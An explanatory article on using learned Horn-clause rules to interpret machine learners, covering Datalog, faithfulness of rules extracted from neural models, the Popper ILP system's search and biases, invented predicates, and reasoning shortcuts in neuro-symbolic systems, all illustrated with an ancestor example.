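# Learned Horn-clause rules as an interpretability method: what they reveal about a learner and what they leave hidden

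## What a Horn clause says and three ways it can describe a learner

A Horn clause is an if-then rule with one conclusion and a list of conditions that must all hold. "X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y" is a Horn clause with a single condition. Inductive logic programming (ILP), a branch of machine learning that Stephen Muggleton founded in 1991, studies programs that learn such rules from examples. Other researchers try to write a set of rules that describes what a trained neural network does.

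Much of the appeal of Horn-clause rules is that people can read them. In *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, a survey of the field, Cropper and Dumančić (2022) write that logic programs "can be easily read by humans, which is crucial for explainable AI". A trained neural network, by contrast, is a large table of numbers. But a readable rule can still be a poor account of what a machine has learned. How far to trust the rule depends on which of at least three quite different connections it has to the machine.

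### One family and two clauses

Take four people. Ann is Bob's parent, Bob is Cal's, and Cal is Dee's. In logical notation:

- parent(ann,bob)
- parent(bob,cal)
- parent(cal,dee)

The word "parent" is a predicate, the name of a relation. The entries in the brackets are terms. A term can be a constant, such as ann, or a variable, which starts with a capital letter and can stand for anyone. A predicate applied to terms, such as parent(X,Y), is an atom. An atom without variables, such as parent(ann,bob), is a fact. A dataset is a finite set of facts. A knowledge graph represents the same dataset with each person as a dot and each fact as a labelled arrow.

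Two clauses define "ancestor". One covers parents:

- ancestor(X,Y) ← parent(X,Y)

The other covers everyone further back:

- ancestor(X,Y) ← parent(X,Z), ancestor(Z,Y)

The arrow means "if" and the comma means "and". The atom to the left of the arrow is the head, and the atoms to the right are the body. In English, you are an ancestor of your children and of anyone your children are ancestors of. The clause with Z is recursive because its body uses the predicate that its head defines. *Datalog*, a chapter of the textbook *Foundations of Databases*, also uses ancestors to introduce recursion. Without recursion, you would need separate clauses for parents, grandparents, great-grandparents and so on, and any list you wrote would stop at some generation.

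(Strictly, a Horn clause has *at most* one conclusion, and logicians call a clause with exactly one a definite clause. Every Horn clause discussed from here on has a head.)

Both clauses belong to Datalog, a restricted language of Horn clauses that bans function symbols and requires every variable in the head to also appear in the body. A function symbol such as mother_of would let a program build mother_of(ann), then mother_of(mother_of(ann)), and so on forever. Without function symbols, a program can only derive facts about people already in the dataset, so it always finishes. The ban also makes Datalog less expressive. Cropper and Dumančić point out that programs that manipulate lists are hard to express in it.

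Applied to the family, the two clauses produce six ancestor facts in three rounds. In the first round, the recursive clause cannot apply because there are no ancestor facts yet. The other clause turns each parent fact into an ancestor fact: ancestor(ann,bob), ancestor(bob,cal) and ancestor(cal,dee). In the second round, the recursive clause uses the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Cal's ancestor to derive ancestor(ann,cal). The same reasoning one generation down gives ancestor(bob,dee). In the third round, the recursive clause combines parent(ann,bob) with ancestor(bob,dee) to derive ancestor(ann,dee). A fourth round adds no new facts.

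Each round applies the immediate consequence operator. For every replacement of variables with constants for which the whole body is already in the dataset, the operator returns the corresponding head. Repeating this until no new facts appear is called materialisation, or forward chaining. *Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2023) describes this paradigm for completing knowledge graphs.

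These programs are monotonic, meaning that new facts never cancel old conclusions. Adding parent(dee,eve), which gives Dee a child, produces four new ancestor facts and removes none. Cropper and Dumančić contrast this with a rule like "happy if it is sunny and not a weekday", where learning that it is a weekday cancels the conclusion. A neural network can easily behave as if it had this kind of exception, which plain Horn clauses can't express.

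### Learners, models and neural networks

The learner is the procedure that turns examples into something that can make predictions, and the model is what it produces. People often confuse the two. In ILP, the learner is a search program and the model is a set of rules. For a neural network, the learner is the training procedure and the model is the trained network. The same learner may well produce a different model from different examples, so you can have a correct description of one model and still know rather little about the learner that produced it.

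A neural network is a function that passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. In the simplest kind, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds another list of numbers, and applies a simple function to each entry of the result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The numbers a layer outputs for a particular input are its activations. Training uses gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps, each reducing the error on some examples. A transformer is a network for sequences, usually of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a list of activations for each position in the sequence. In each layer, attention brings information from other positions into each position, in proportions that the network computes from the activations. A small ordinary network then processes each position separately. Large language models are mostly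 transformers trained to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text.

Nothing in those layers looks like a Horn clause. Anyone can inspect all the weights of an ordinary network, but the ancestor rule isn't written down anywhere in them.

### Three relations between rules and a model

In ILP, the rules are the model. The learner searches through candidate programs for one that fits the examples, and the program it returns makes the predictions. If it returns the two ancestor clauses, the model checks whether Ann is an ancestor of Dee only by running those clauses. The clauses therefore can't misdescribe the model, even if they are wrong about families.

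A second family of methods trains a model by gradient descent but builds it so that its weights correspond to the parts of a rule, which lets researchers read rules off the weights afterwards. One example is DRUM (Sadeghian et al., 2019). For each possible head predicate, DRUM stores weights between 0 and 1 for every predicate that could fill each position in the body. In the simplest version, the score of the recursive ancestor clause is the weight on "parent" in position one times the weight on "ancestor" in position two. Researchers then extract the rules that score above some threshold.

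DRUM makes its predictions by adding up weighted paths through the graph and checking whether the total is high enough. It doesn't run the list of rules, though the list looks just like the output of an ILP system. The rules do resemble the weights, but they can give different predictions from the model. In *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) construct a small DRUM model that diagnoses Alice with flu only if she has been in contact with at least two flu patients, whereas the natural rule, "contact with a flu patient", applies after one. They also prove that for some DRUM models no Datalog program gives the same predictions on every dataset.

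In the remaining relation, the model contains no rules, and a researcher fits some to its behaviour from outside, without assuming that they resemble its inner workings. Craven and Shavlik did this in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* with an algorithm called Trepan. It gives a trained network cases, some of them made up for the purpose, records the answers, and grows a decision tree that reproduces them. The output is a tree of yes-or-no tests rather than a set of Horn clauses, but its relation to the network is the same. A simpler model that stands in for another in this way is called a surrogate. Trepan needs only answers, so it would work equally well on an opaque system that isn't a neural network, but it never examines how the network reached them.

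### Sound, complete, faithful, and mostly in agreement

The obvious check on rules read from a model or fitted to one is whether they make the same predictions as the model. Researchers haven't always checked this carefully. In *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022) complain that researchers often claim without justification that their extracted rules "approximate" or "explain" a model, and judge the rules by inspecting them. The three propose exact definitions instead.

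For example, a network might take parent facts as input and predict ancestor(X,Y) exactly when Y is X's child or grandchild. It would therefore miss great-grandchildren and all later descendants.

Rules are sound for a model if, on every possible dataset, the model predicts everything the rules derive. The clause ancestor(X,Y) ← parent(X,Y) is sound for the imaginary network, since the network always predicts that parents are ancestors. Rules are complete for a model if, on every possible dataset, they derive everything the model predicts. The parent clause alone is incomplete because it doesn't derive ancestor(ann,cal), which the network predicts. Adding clauses for grandparents and great-grandparents makes the set complete but unsound, because it then derives ancestor(ann,dee), which the network doesn't predict. Rules that are both sound and complete are faithful. The parent clause and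 the grandparent clause, ancestor(X,Y) ← parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y), are together faithful to this network.

In another of Wang and colleagues' medical examples, a model diagnoses Alice with flu, and her only symptom is a fever, which can indicate flu or tuberculosis. A rule that assigns patients every disease their symptoms can indicate would be unsound, because it would also diagnose Alice with tuberculosis, which the model did not. An incomplete set of rules might fail to explain the flu diagnosis. Some networks have outputs for which no sound Datalog rule exists. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) gives a way to identify these outputs and takes the lack of a sound rule as a sign that they are not monotonic.

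A claim that a recursive program is faithful to a model must specify how many times the rules are applied. Wang and colleagues apply the immediate consequence operator once when they compare rules with a model, as does *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025). Applying the recursive ancestor program once to the bare parent facts gives three ancestor facts, fewer than the imaginary network predicts. Applying it until no new facts appear gives six, one more than the network predicts.

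Showing that rules and a model agree on every possible dataset takes a proof, because nobody can test every dataset. Fidelity is easier to measure. It is the share of a sample of inputs on which the rules and the model agree, so it can change with the sample even when the rules and the model stay the same. For example, the four-person family has twelve ordered pairs of different people. The imaginary network and the full recursive program, run to the end, disagree only about Ann and Dee, so fidelity is 11 out of 12, or about 92%. In a single line of descent ten people long, the program finds 45 ancestor pairs and the network finds only 17 of them. They disagree on 28 of the 90 ordered pairs, and fidelity falls to 69%.

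Fidelity is also different from accuracy, which measures agreement with the right answers. Craven and Shavlik report both. Across four problems, their trees matched the networks on between 85.7% and 95.9% of test cases. The lowest figure came from a task about DNA sequences called promoters, where the tree gave the correct answer slightly more often (87.6%) than it agreed with the network.

The ILP terms "complete" and "consistent" can be misleading. A complete set of rules derives all the positive examples, and a consistent set derives none of the negative ones. Both terms describe how the rules fit the training examples, not how well they match another model. Rules can therefore fit every example and still be unfaithful to a network that also fits every example.

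### What one might want to know about a learner

If the rules are faithful, you can predict what the model will do on a new family of any size without running the model. Morris and colleagues also present faithfulness as a way to ensure that rules "truly capture the reasons" behind a prediction. That seems too strong, since the definition only compares outputs. Mashkova and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion*, note that interpretability researchers use "faithful" differently, to mean that an explanation reflects the model's computation.

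The ancestor program shows that the same result can come from different methods. Replacing its recursive clause with ancestor(X,Y) ← ancestor(X,Z), ancestor(Z,Y) gives the same final list of ancestors for any set of parent facts, but changes how the program derives it. The original program extends each chain by one generation per round, while the new one can join two long chains together. On a line of nine people, the original needs eight rounds to connect the oldest to the youngest, and the new one needs four. You couldn't tell from the final list alone which program had produced it.

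The list would not show how a network represents a family internally, either. The word "parent" in an extracted rule is a label, and the network might instead encode something like a generation number. Researchers have to examine the activations to find out, for example with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a chosen property from them.

A person might also ask why the learner produced this model and not another. Suppose the positive training examples include parents and grandparents but no ancestors further back. The recursive clause and the plain grandparent clause both fit them. Which one an ILP system returns depends on how it ranks candidate rules and on its language bias, the limits someone set in advance on the rules it may consider. If those limits ruled out recursion, the system could not have found the recursive clause, however well it fitted, and you couldn't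 tell that from the clause it returned.

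## How a program learns the ancestor rule from examples

An ILP problem starts with background knowledge, B, and two sets of examples. For the four-person family, B is the three parent facts. Suppose someone has labelled all sixteen ordered pairs, including each person paired with themselves. The positive examples, E+, are then the six true ancestor facts. The negative examples, E−, are the other ten pairs, such as ancestor(bob,ann) and ancestor(ann,ann). The learner has to find a set of rules H, the hypothesis, such that:

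- B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E+
- B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E−

The symbol ∪ combines the rules with the background facts, and ⊨ means "entails". In Datalog, B and H entail exactly the facts we have after applying the rules repeatedly until they add nothing new.

These conditions are weak. A plain list of the six positive examples would meet them, and so would various odd programs that happen to work for Ann, Bob, Cal and Dee. There are also far too many programs to try one by one. Cropper and Dumančić point out that the space of possible programs is infinite unless someone restricts it, and even a tight restriction leaves a lot. If we allow only the predicates "parent" and "ancestor", with at most two clauses, two conditions per clause and three variables per clause, a formula in *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) gives a maximum of 1,185,030 programs, though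 many of them are the same program with the variables renamed. With six variables and six conditions, there are over six billion possible clauses, even before they are combined into programs.

### Learning from failed guesses

Cropper and Morel's system, Popper, gets through this space by making each wrong guess rule out many others. They named it after the philosopher Karl Popper, whose idea of falsification inspired it. The user first lists which predicates may appear where. For the family, three lines are enough:

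- head_pred(ancestor,2).
- body_pred(parent,2).
- enable_recursion.

The 2 is the number of terms each predicate takes, and the last line lets "ancestor" appear in bodies as well as heads. Popper then repeats three steps.

In the generate step, a constraint solver generates a program that satisfies every restriction so far, trying smaller programs first. A program's size is the number of atoms it contains, including the heads of its clauses. Cropper and Morel call these atoms literals. The ancestor program has five, two in the clause for parents and three in the recursive clause. In the test step, Popper runs the program on the examples in Prolog, a logic programming language. If the program fails, Popper uses the failure in the constrain step to give the solver new restrictions.

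An early candidate for the family is:

- ancestor(A,B) ← parent(A,B)

The clause ancestor(A,B) ← parent(A,B) derives three of the six positive examples and no negative ones, so it is too specific. Adding a condition to a clause can only make it derive less, so every stricter version must fail too. Popper therefore rules out all its specialisations, such as ancestor(A,B) ← parent(A,B), parent(B,C), which covers only children who have children of their own. Popper still allows programs that keep the clause and add a different one, and the correct program is one of these.

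At size three, the solver might propose:

- ancestor(A,B) ← parent(A,C), parent(D,B)

In English, anyone who has a child is an ancestor of anyone who has a parent. This derives all six positive examples, but it also makes Bob and Cal their own ancestors and Cal an ancestor of Bob. It is too general. Adding clauses to a program can only make it derive more, so Popper bars every program that contains this clause. (Users can also ban variables that occur only once, like C and D here, and then the solver never proposes the clause.)

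Popper can rule out even more programs when a candidate derives no positive examples. The reversed clause ancestor(A,B) ← parent(B,A), for example, derives none. It can't help any non-recursive program, so Popper bars all non-recursive programs that contain it or a stricter version of it. Recursive programs have to be exempt because they may need a clause that derives no positive examples by itself. If E+ held only ancestor(ann,cal) and ancestor(ann,dee), the clause ancestor(A,B) ← parent(A,B) would derive neither, but the recursive program would still need it.

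No program with fewer than five literals passes the test. At five, the solver finds a program that combines the parent clause with ancestor(A,B) ← parent(A,C), ancestor(C,B). This program derives all six positive examples and none of the ten negatives, so Popper returns it, though it may instead return one of two other recursive programs of the same size that also pass. Cropper and Morel prove that Popper finds a smallest fitting program if one exists within its limits and every candidate is guaranteed to finish running.

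Searching whole programs matters for recursion because the recursive clause derives nothing by itself. It needs an ancestor fact to start from. Older systems such as FOIL build a program one clause at a time, and Cropper and Morel say that this is why such systems have difficulty with recursive programs. Morel and Cropper's later paper, *Learning Logic Programs by Explaining Their Failures*, describes how to learn more from each failed test by tracing it to particular conditions in the candidate program. For example, nobody in the family is their own parent, so one failure could be enough to rule out every clause that requires parent(C,C).

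Metagol, another ILP system, also needs the user to supply templates for clauses, called metarules. A common one is Chain, P(A,B) ← Q(A,C), R(C,B), where P, Q and R are blanks for predicates. Metagol fills in the blanks while trying to prove a positive example. To prove ancestor(ann,cal), it can set P to "ancestor", Q to "parent" and C to Bob, and then needs an R that holds between Bob and Cal. Choosing "parent" gives the grandparent clause. Choosing "ancestor" gives the recursive clause and leaves ancestor(bob,cal) to prove with another template. Cropper and Morel consider metarules a much stronger bias than Popper's declarations, because they fix the exact shape of every clause. If you replaced Chain with P(A,B) ← Q(A,C), P(C,B), for instance, Metagol could no longer produce the grandparent clause. Users have to know which templates to supply, and *Learning Higher-Order Logic Programs from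 Failures* calls this "an art in all but the simplest of cases".

### What you can read off the finished program

If Popper returns the usual recursive program, each of the program's predictions has a proof. For Ann and Dee, the proof is the three-round derivation shown earlier. Each step applies one clause to facts you can check, and nothing else went into the prediction.

You can also predict what the program will do with families nobody has tried. In a single line of descent with n people, it will find n(n−1)/2 ancestor pairs. Its mistakes are just as easy to predict. If a clerical error made Dee a parent of Ann, the program would conclude that each of the four people is an ancestor of everyone, including themselves.

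*Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (Borys and Stepanova, 2026) reports this kind of generalisation in a simulated robot task. Popper learned a recursive definition of a tower from examples two and three blocks high. The definition also worked for towers of four blocks, once the researchers had supplied the fact that wood goes on the fourth level.

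You can also easily see the effect of deleting a clause. Deletion can never add a conclusion. Without the recursive clause, the program finds only the three parent pairs, and without the parent clause it finds no ancestors.

### A tie after two generations

The program is much less informative about why the learner chose it, as the earlier tie between the grandparent clause and the recursive clause suggests. To reproduce that tie here, take ancestor(ann,dee) out of E+ and leave it unlabelled. Two programs now fit. Both contain the parent clause, and they differ in the other one:

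- Grandparent program: ancestor(X,Y) ← parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y)
- Recursive program: ancestor(X,Y) ← parent(X,Z), ancestor(Z,Y)

Each program has five literals and derives all five positive examples and no negatives, but only the recursive one derives that Ann is an ancestor of Dee. Either condition in this clause can use either predicate, which gives four programs of the same size that fit the examples, three of them recursive.

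The examples can't settle the choice, but the language bias may. Popper leaves recursion off unless the user turns it on, and the documentation for Logic and Learning Lab's *Popper* (2021) advises against using it where possible because it takes a lot of computation. Someone who leaves out the enable_recursion line will get the grandparent program and could easily attribute that result to the examples instead of the setting.

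Background knowledge can also change which program Popper returns. If the user adds grandparent facts to B and allows "grandparent" in rule bodies, then "ancestor if parent" and "ancestor if grandparent" together have four literals. The recursive program has five, so Popper will return the shorter program even with recursion switched on.

The original two programs are the same length only because the examples stop at two generations, so a preference for short programs doesn't favour either. Writing a separate clause for each of k generations takes k(k+3)/2 literals, which is two for one generation, five for two and nine for three. The recursive program always takes five. A learner that minimises size will therefore equate ancestors with parents if its examples cover only one generation. If they cover three, it will extend ancestry back indefinitely, though neither conclusion follows from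 the examples alone.

The result also depends on the order of search. The original Popper stops at the first program that passes, so with recursion on, it returns whichever of the four the solver proposes first. *Symmetry breaking for inductive logic programming* (2025) describes an extra step in newer versions. Popper saves any candidate that derives at least one positive example and no negatives, then looks for the smallest combination of saved programs that covers all the positives. In the two-generation case, it would save the parent clause at size two and the grandparent clause at size three. It could then combine them before generating any five-literal candidates. Popper updates the maximum size for the rest of the search after it finds a combination, so it would presumably never reach the recursive program. A software update could therefore change what the system learns from the same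 files.

### Same meaning, different behaviour

Another of the tied programs has this recursive clause:

- ancestor(X,Y) ← ancestor(X,Z), parent(Z,Y)

X is an ancestor of Y if X is an ancestor of one of Y's parents. This is logically the same as the usual version. If you run either program by materialisation, you get the same ancestors for every set of parent facts.

Prolog instead starts from a question and searches backwards for a proof, trying clauses from top to bottom and conditions from left to right. If you ask the usual program whether Dee is an ancestor of Ann, Prolog checks whether Dee is Ann's parent, then looks for children of Dee, finds none and answers no.

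The rewritten program never answers whether Dee is an ancestor of Ann. Dee isn't Ann's parent, so Prolog moves on to the recursive clause, which first requires finding a descendant of Dee. Prolog looks for Dee's children, finds none, and tries the recursive clause again, which requires the same thing. It repeats this step until it runs out of memory. The program does confirm that Ann is an ancestor of Dee, provided the parent clause comes first. If you swap the two clauses, it loops on that question too.

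So even a reader who fully understands a program's logical meaning may not know whether it will finish. Whether it finishes can also affect learning, because Popper tests its candidates in Prolog and cuts off any that run too long. Logic and Learning Lab list a default limit of 0.001 seconds per example for recursive programs. Users can also ban left-recursive clauses, such as the rewritten one.

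### Less help from the user

Several recent systems try to reduce what the user has to specify. In *Teaching a Minimalist Machine to Discover Recursive Programs for Arithmetic*, Magiera, Wiebel-Herboth and Jäkel (2026) gave their learner a few patterns for facts and a single pattern for rules, but no template for recursion. The rule pattern has two conditions and three variables, and either condition can use any known predicate or the predicate being learned. If the learner knew only "parent" and were learning "ancestor", it could form 324 rules, because there are four choices of predicates and 81 arrangements of the variables for each.

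Magiera and colleagues taught the learner arithmetic through a sequence of lessons modelled on primary school, starting from an empty knowledge base. It learned recursive programs for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It learned its first recursive rule, for addition, after 73 terms of the curriculum. It had to test around 100,000 candidates for several later rules, because each new predicate adds more ways to fill the pattern.

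This is good evidence that a learner can find recursion without a special template, but a fair amount of bias remains. The system tries candidates in a fixed order and keeps the first clause that fits. If it had already learned the parent clause, it would learn either the grandparent clause or a recursive one from the two-generation examples, depending only on which it tried first. The teacher also chooses the examples, the intermediate concepts and the order of the lessons, and Magiera and colleagues acknowledge that this shifts much of the hard work onto the teacher.

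Poker, a system described in Patsantzis's *Self-Supervised Inductive Logic Programming* (2025), learns without hand-picked negative examples. Its templates are general enough for a whole class of programs, so nobody has to tailor them to each task. From three strings of ones followed by equally many zeros, plus some unlabelled strings, Poker learned a recursive grammar for the pattern. It provisionally treats each unlabelled example as negative and discards every candidate program that accepts it. If the remaining candidates fail to cover a known positive example, Poker relabels the unlabelled example as positive.

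On the two-generation family, this procedure would probably mislabel ancestor(ann,dee) as negative. That label would eliminate the recursive programs, but the grandparent program would still cover all five positive examples, so Poker would detect no contradiction and keep the label. It would thus break the tie in favour of the narrower program, although no one had written that preference into its templates. Patsantzis acknowledges that the labelling can make errors.

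Other current uses of Popper deliberately restrict the bias. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) describes a system that checks a language model's reasoning steps against a table that Popper learns. The table contains only facts of the form compose(r1,r2,r3), meaning that relation r1 followed by r2 gives r3. Even with this restriction, an entry like compose(parent,ancestor,ancestor) could serve as the recursive clause.

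### Noisy examples

Real examples contain mistakes, which the original Popper couldn't handle. If someone wrongly labelled ancestor(ann,dee) as negative, Popper would have to reject the recursive program and return the grandparent program. According to *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data*, most ILP systems can learn from noisy examples but have trouble with recursive programs.

Popper now has an option for noisy data that looks for the program with the minimum description length, which balances the program's size against the number of exceptions to it. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) gives one version of the cost as the number of literals, plus the number of negative examples the program wrongly derives, plus the number of positive examples it misses.

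This works well when there are plenty of examples. For example, a line of descent might have ten people, with every pair labelled and one great-grandparent wrongly marked as a non-ancestor. The recursive program has five literals and makes one error, for a total of 6. The grandparent program also has five literals but misses 27 positive examples, for a total of 32.

With few examples, a learner that minimizes literals plus errors can dismiss correct examples as noise. In the two-generation version of the four-person family, the parent clause alone has two literals and misses two positive examples, for a total of 4. The grandparent and recursive programs both total 5, so the learner chooses the parent clause and treats both grandparent examples as mistakes.

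A different cost function can reverse this. *Efficient rule induction by ignoring pointless rules* (2025) minimises errors first and size second, which would rule out the parent clause and bring back the original tie. In *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, Hocquette and Cropper tested seven standard cost functions on over 20 domains because it is still unclear how to choose between them. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* attaches probabilities to rules, so a rule can have exceptions.

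### Is the bias really written down?

Someone who favours ILP can fairly reply that the bias is visible in the input files, which show whether recursion was allowed and which predicates the learner could use. Anyone with those files can change a line, run the search again and see whether the learned rule changes. A neural network also has biases, from its architecture and training procedure, but they aren't written down as a list of permitted rules.

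I think the reply is right about predicates, background facts and templates, but it is weaker for other things that can decide the outcome, since some limits are defaults that needn't appear in the user's files. Logic and Learning Lab lists defaults of six variables and six conditions per clause. A clause that spells out a chain of k parents needs k+1 variables, so with recursion off, a user who kept these defaults couldn't get a definition of "ancestor" that went back more than five generations.

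The learned program can also depend on the time limit. Popper's default is 20 minutes, and *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) explains that when time runs out, the system returns the best program it has found. You can't tell from the program whether the search had finished. The order in which a solver proposes equally small programs is a side effect of how the solver works, and perhaps nobody chose it or wrote it down as a preference.

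Patsantzis observes that users usually tailor the background knowledge to the program they want and choose negative examples to stop the learner from overgeneralising. Some of what looks like learning may therefore be knowledge the user supplied. Borys and Stepanova, for example, specified the predicates and biases for their robot task by hand, and allowed recursion for the tower rule, which was recursive in the program that generated their data.

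The choice of examples also made a large difference. The tower rule took 166 demonstrations on average to learn reliably, but only 50 when the demonstrations were chosen by hand. Learned rules could produce the right towers without logically matching the intended rules, so success at the task didn't guarantee that Popper had found them.

Ties are fairly simple to check for. Cropper and Morel describe a constraint that bars one specific program and nothing else. They used it for a comparison in their experiments, but you could also apply it to the program Popper returns and search again with the same settings. If Popper then finds another program of the same size, the examples don't determine which one is right. For the two-generation family, with recursion allowed, repeating this with the original Popper would find both the grandparent program and the recursive ones. These give different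 answers for Ann and Dee, so asking someone about that pair would help decide between them.

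## What the predicates in a learned rule refer to

In the examples so far, a person typed in the parent facts, so we knew what "parent" referred to. But some learners invent predicates, and others take their facts from a neural network that processes images or documents. The rules they print can look just as clear as the ancestor clauses, even when a reader can't tell from them what the predicates refer to.

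### Helpers with made-up names

Suppose a learner knows everyone's mother and father, has no predicate for "parent", and must define "grandparent". It could write a clause for each of the four combinations, such as the mother of a father, which takes twelve literals. Or it could make up a helper:

- grandparent(X,Y) ← inv(X,Z), inv(Z,Y)
- inv(X,Y) ← mother(X,Y)
- inv(X,Y) ← father(X,Y)

*Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) uses this program to illustrate predicate invention. The program has only seven literals, so inventing "inv" suits a learner that favors short programs.

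To understand the first clause, you have to unfold the helper, which means replacing "inv" with its definition, and then recognise "mother or father" as "parent". That's easy here, but you do have to look. The learner could equally have produced this:

- grandparent(X,Y) ← inv(Z,X), inv(Y,Z)
- inv(X,Y) ← mother(Y,X)
- inv(X,Y) ← father(Y,X)

This program is the same length and finds the same grandparents, but "inv" now means "child".

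Unfolding gets harder as programs grow, and Gentili and colleagues note that choosing good names usually takes a subject expert. They asked language models to suggest names for the helpers in some hand-written rules and concluded that the approach has potential. But a suggested name can be wrong, and testing the program won't reveal the error. If you renamed the second "inv" to "parent", the program would find the same grandparents as before.

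Some helper predicates have no clauses to unfold. Gentili and colleagues describe an earlier system that had data on the genres and languages of films and solved for a missing relation between the two, producing a matrix of numbers. A user could call it "genre_lang", but that name adds little to the fact that the matrix links genres with languages.

### Helpers that are vectors

In *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Rule Induction*, Glanois, Feng and colleagues (2021) give every predicate an embedding, a list of numbers that the system adjusts during training. Their rule templates have slots for predicates, and each slot has an embedding too. The more closely a predicate's embedding matches a slot's, the larger its share of that slot, and the shares add up to 1. The model uses all the shares to make its predictions, but to print a rule, the researchers keep only the predicate with the largest share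 in each slot.

To understand a rule, a reader still has to replace the printed helper predicates with their definitions. For example, one rule for "vase" requires aux(X,Y) and flowers(Y), where aux(X,Y) holds if Y is on X or X is with Y. Under this rule, a vase is something that has flowers on it or with it.

But unfolding a printed helper may not give you the helper that the model uses. If "mother" has a share of 0.6 in a slot and "father" has 0.4, the model's helper is closer to "parent, preferably the mother", because fathers still count for 0.4. The printed clause is only inv(X,Y) ← mother(X,Y), so a reader would reasonably conclude that "inv" means "mother".

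Glanois and colleagues add a training penalty that pushes the shares towards 0 or 1. On 15 small ILP tasks, the printed rules succeeded exactly as often as the model. On a harder task, recognising cars from the relations between objects in photographs, accuracy fell from 63% for the model to 49% for the printed rules with random starting embeddings, and from 75% to 60% with the best starting embeddings. The printed rules did better than the model on a measure of recall, so the two were clearly different classifiers on this task.

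### Right answers from the wrong concepts

A neural network can also supply the facts that rules work on. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, a network turns raw input, such as an image, into concepts, and fixed rules turn the concepts into an answer. The training data usually contain only inputs and correct answers, because labelling every concept takes a lot of work. The network can therefore learn any concepts from which the rules produce the correct answers.

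Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate the problem with a self-driving car. Two rules determine when it stops:

- stop ← pedestrian
- stop ← red_light

A network labels each dashcam image for whether it contains a pedestrian and whether it contains a red light. If the network mixes up the two, the car still stops every time it should. More images won't correct the mistake, because both concepts lead to the same action in all of them.

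A scene can contain a pedestrian, a red light, both or neither. The network has to recognise "neither", or the car would stop for no reason. But it can classify each of the other three kinds of scene as any of those three and still get every label right. This allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, only one of which is intended.

Mappings like the other 26 are called reasoning shortcuts. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, define them formally. For an input x, the network with weights θ gives each combination of concepts c a probability pθ(c | x). The probability of a label is the sum of these over every c from which the rules produce that label. Training tries to maximise L(θ), the average logarithm of the probability of the correct label. The system takes a reasoning shortcut if:

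- L(θ) = max L(θ′), over all possible weights θ′
- pθ(C | X) ≠ p*(G | X)

Here p*(G | X) gives the intended concepts for each input. The network's weights fit the labels as well as any could, but its concepts aren't the intended ones.

Marconato and colleagues point out that this is harmless if you only want correct labels. It causes problems when someone reads the concepts or uses them for something else. If the car stops for a pedestrian, the explanation will include a red light. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, with a rule that it may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

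### Turning a family upside down

The ancestor rules allow the same kind of mistake. Let same_line(X,Y) hold when either person is an ancestor of the other:

- same_line(X,Y) ← ancestor(X,Y)
- same_line(X,Y) ← ancestor(Y,X)

This example keeps the two ancestor clauses and gives Ann a second child, Fay. A network gets the parent facts from scanned birth records. Each record names one parent and one child, and the network has to work out which is which. It trains only on labels for same_line.

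A network that reads the records correctly supplies parent(ann,bob), parent(bob,cal), parent(cal,dee) and parent(ann,fay). These five people form ten pairs. The rules classify seven of the pairs as being in the same line, all except Fay's pairings with Bob, Cal and Dee.

Now suppose the network swaps parent and child on every record. It supplies parent(bob,ann), parent(cal,bob), parent(dee,cal) and parent(fay,ann). The ancestor clauses derive the same seven pairs, but with the names in each pair reversed. Since same_line ignores the order, every label is still right.

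The same thing would happen in any family, because reversing all the parent facts reverses all the ancestor facts and does nothing else. No number of same_line labels could expose the swap, and neither could the printed rules, which are identical. But on ancestor queries, the system with the swapped network gets only 6 of the 20 ordered pairs right, the ones in which neither person is an ancestor of the other. It classifies Dee as an ancestor of Ann, Bob and Cal, and Ann as an ancestor of nobody.

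### When the labels settle the meaning

Pedestrians and red lights are interchangeable because swapping them leaves the stopping rule unchanged. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) study such symmetries in general in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. They ask which ways of matching a network's outputs with concepts satisfy the constraints. If only the intended matching does, there are no shortcuts. Most of their theory covers only one-to-one matchings, in which no two outputs share a concept.

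One of their puzzles has four outputs, which should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 in that order. The first and last must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. The first output can be any of the four digits, which fixes the last. The remaining two digits can go in either order, so there are eight solutions, seven of which are shortcuts.

One test is to swap two concepts everywhere and see whether the constraints still hold. If they do, as with parent and child, the labels don't determine the meaning. Takemura and colleagues show that the meaning can remain undetermined even when every such swap breaks a constraint. Suppose three outputs should stand for 0, 1 and 2, where each must be one more than the one before, and 0 comes after 2. Swapping any two digits breaks a constraint, but moving all three at once gives 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1, which both fit as well as 0, 1, 2.

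The symmetries also affect how many concept labels you would need. One label is enough for the three rotating digits, since fixing any of them fixes the rest. The four-digit puzzle takes two, because learning that the second output is 1 still leaves two solutions, which differ by a swap of the first and last digits. For the birth records, one label is enough if the network has to treat all records alike. A more flexible network could read one family correctly and swap parents and children in an unrelated family, so you would need a label for each family.

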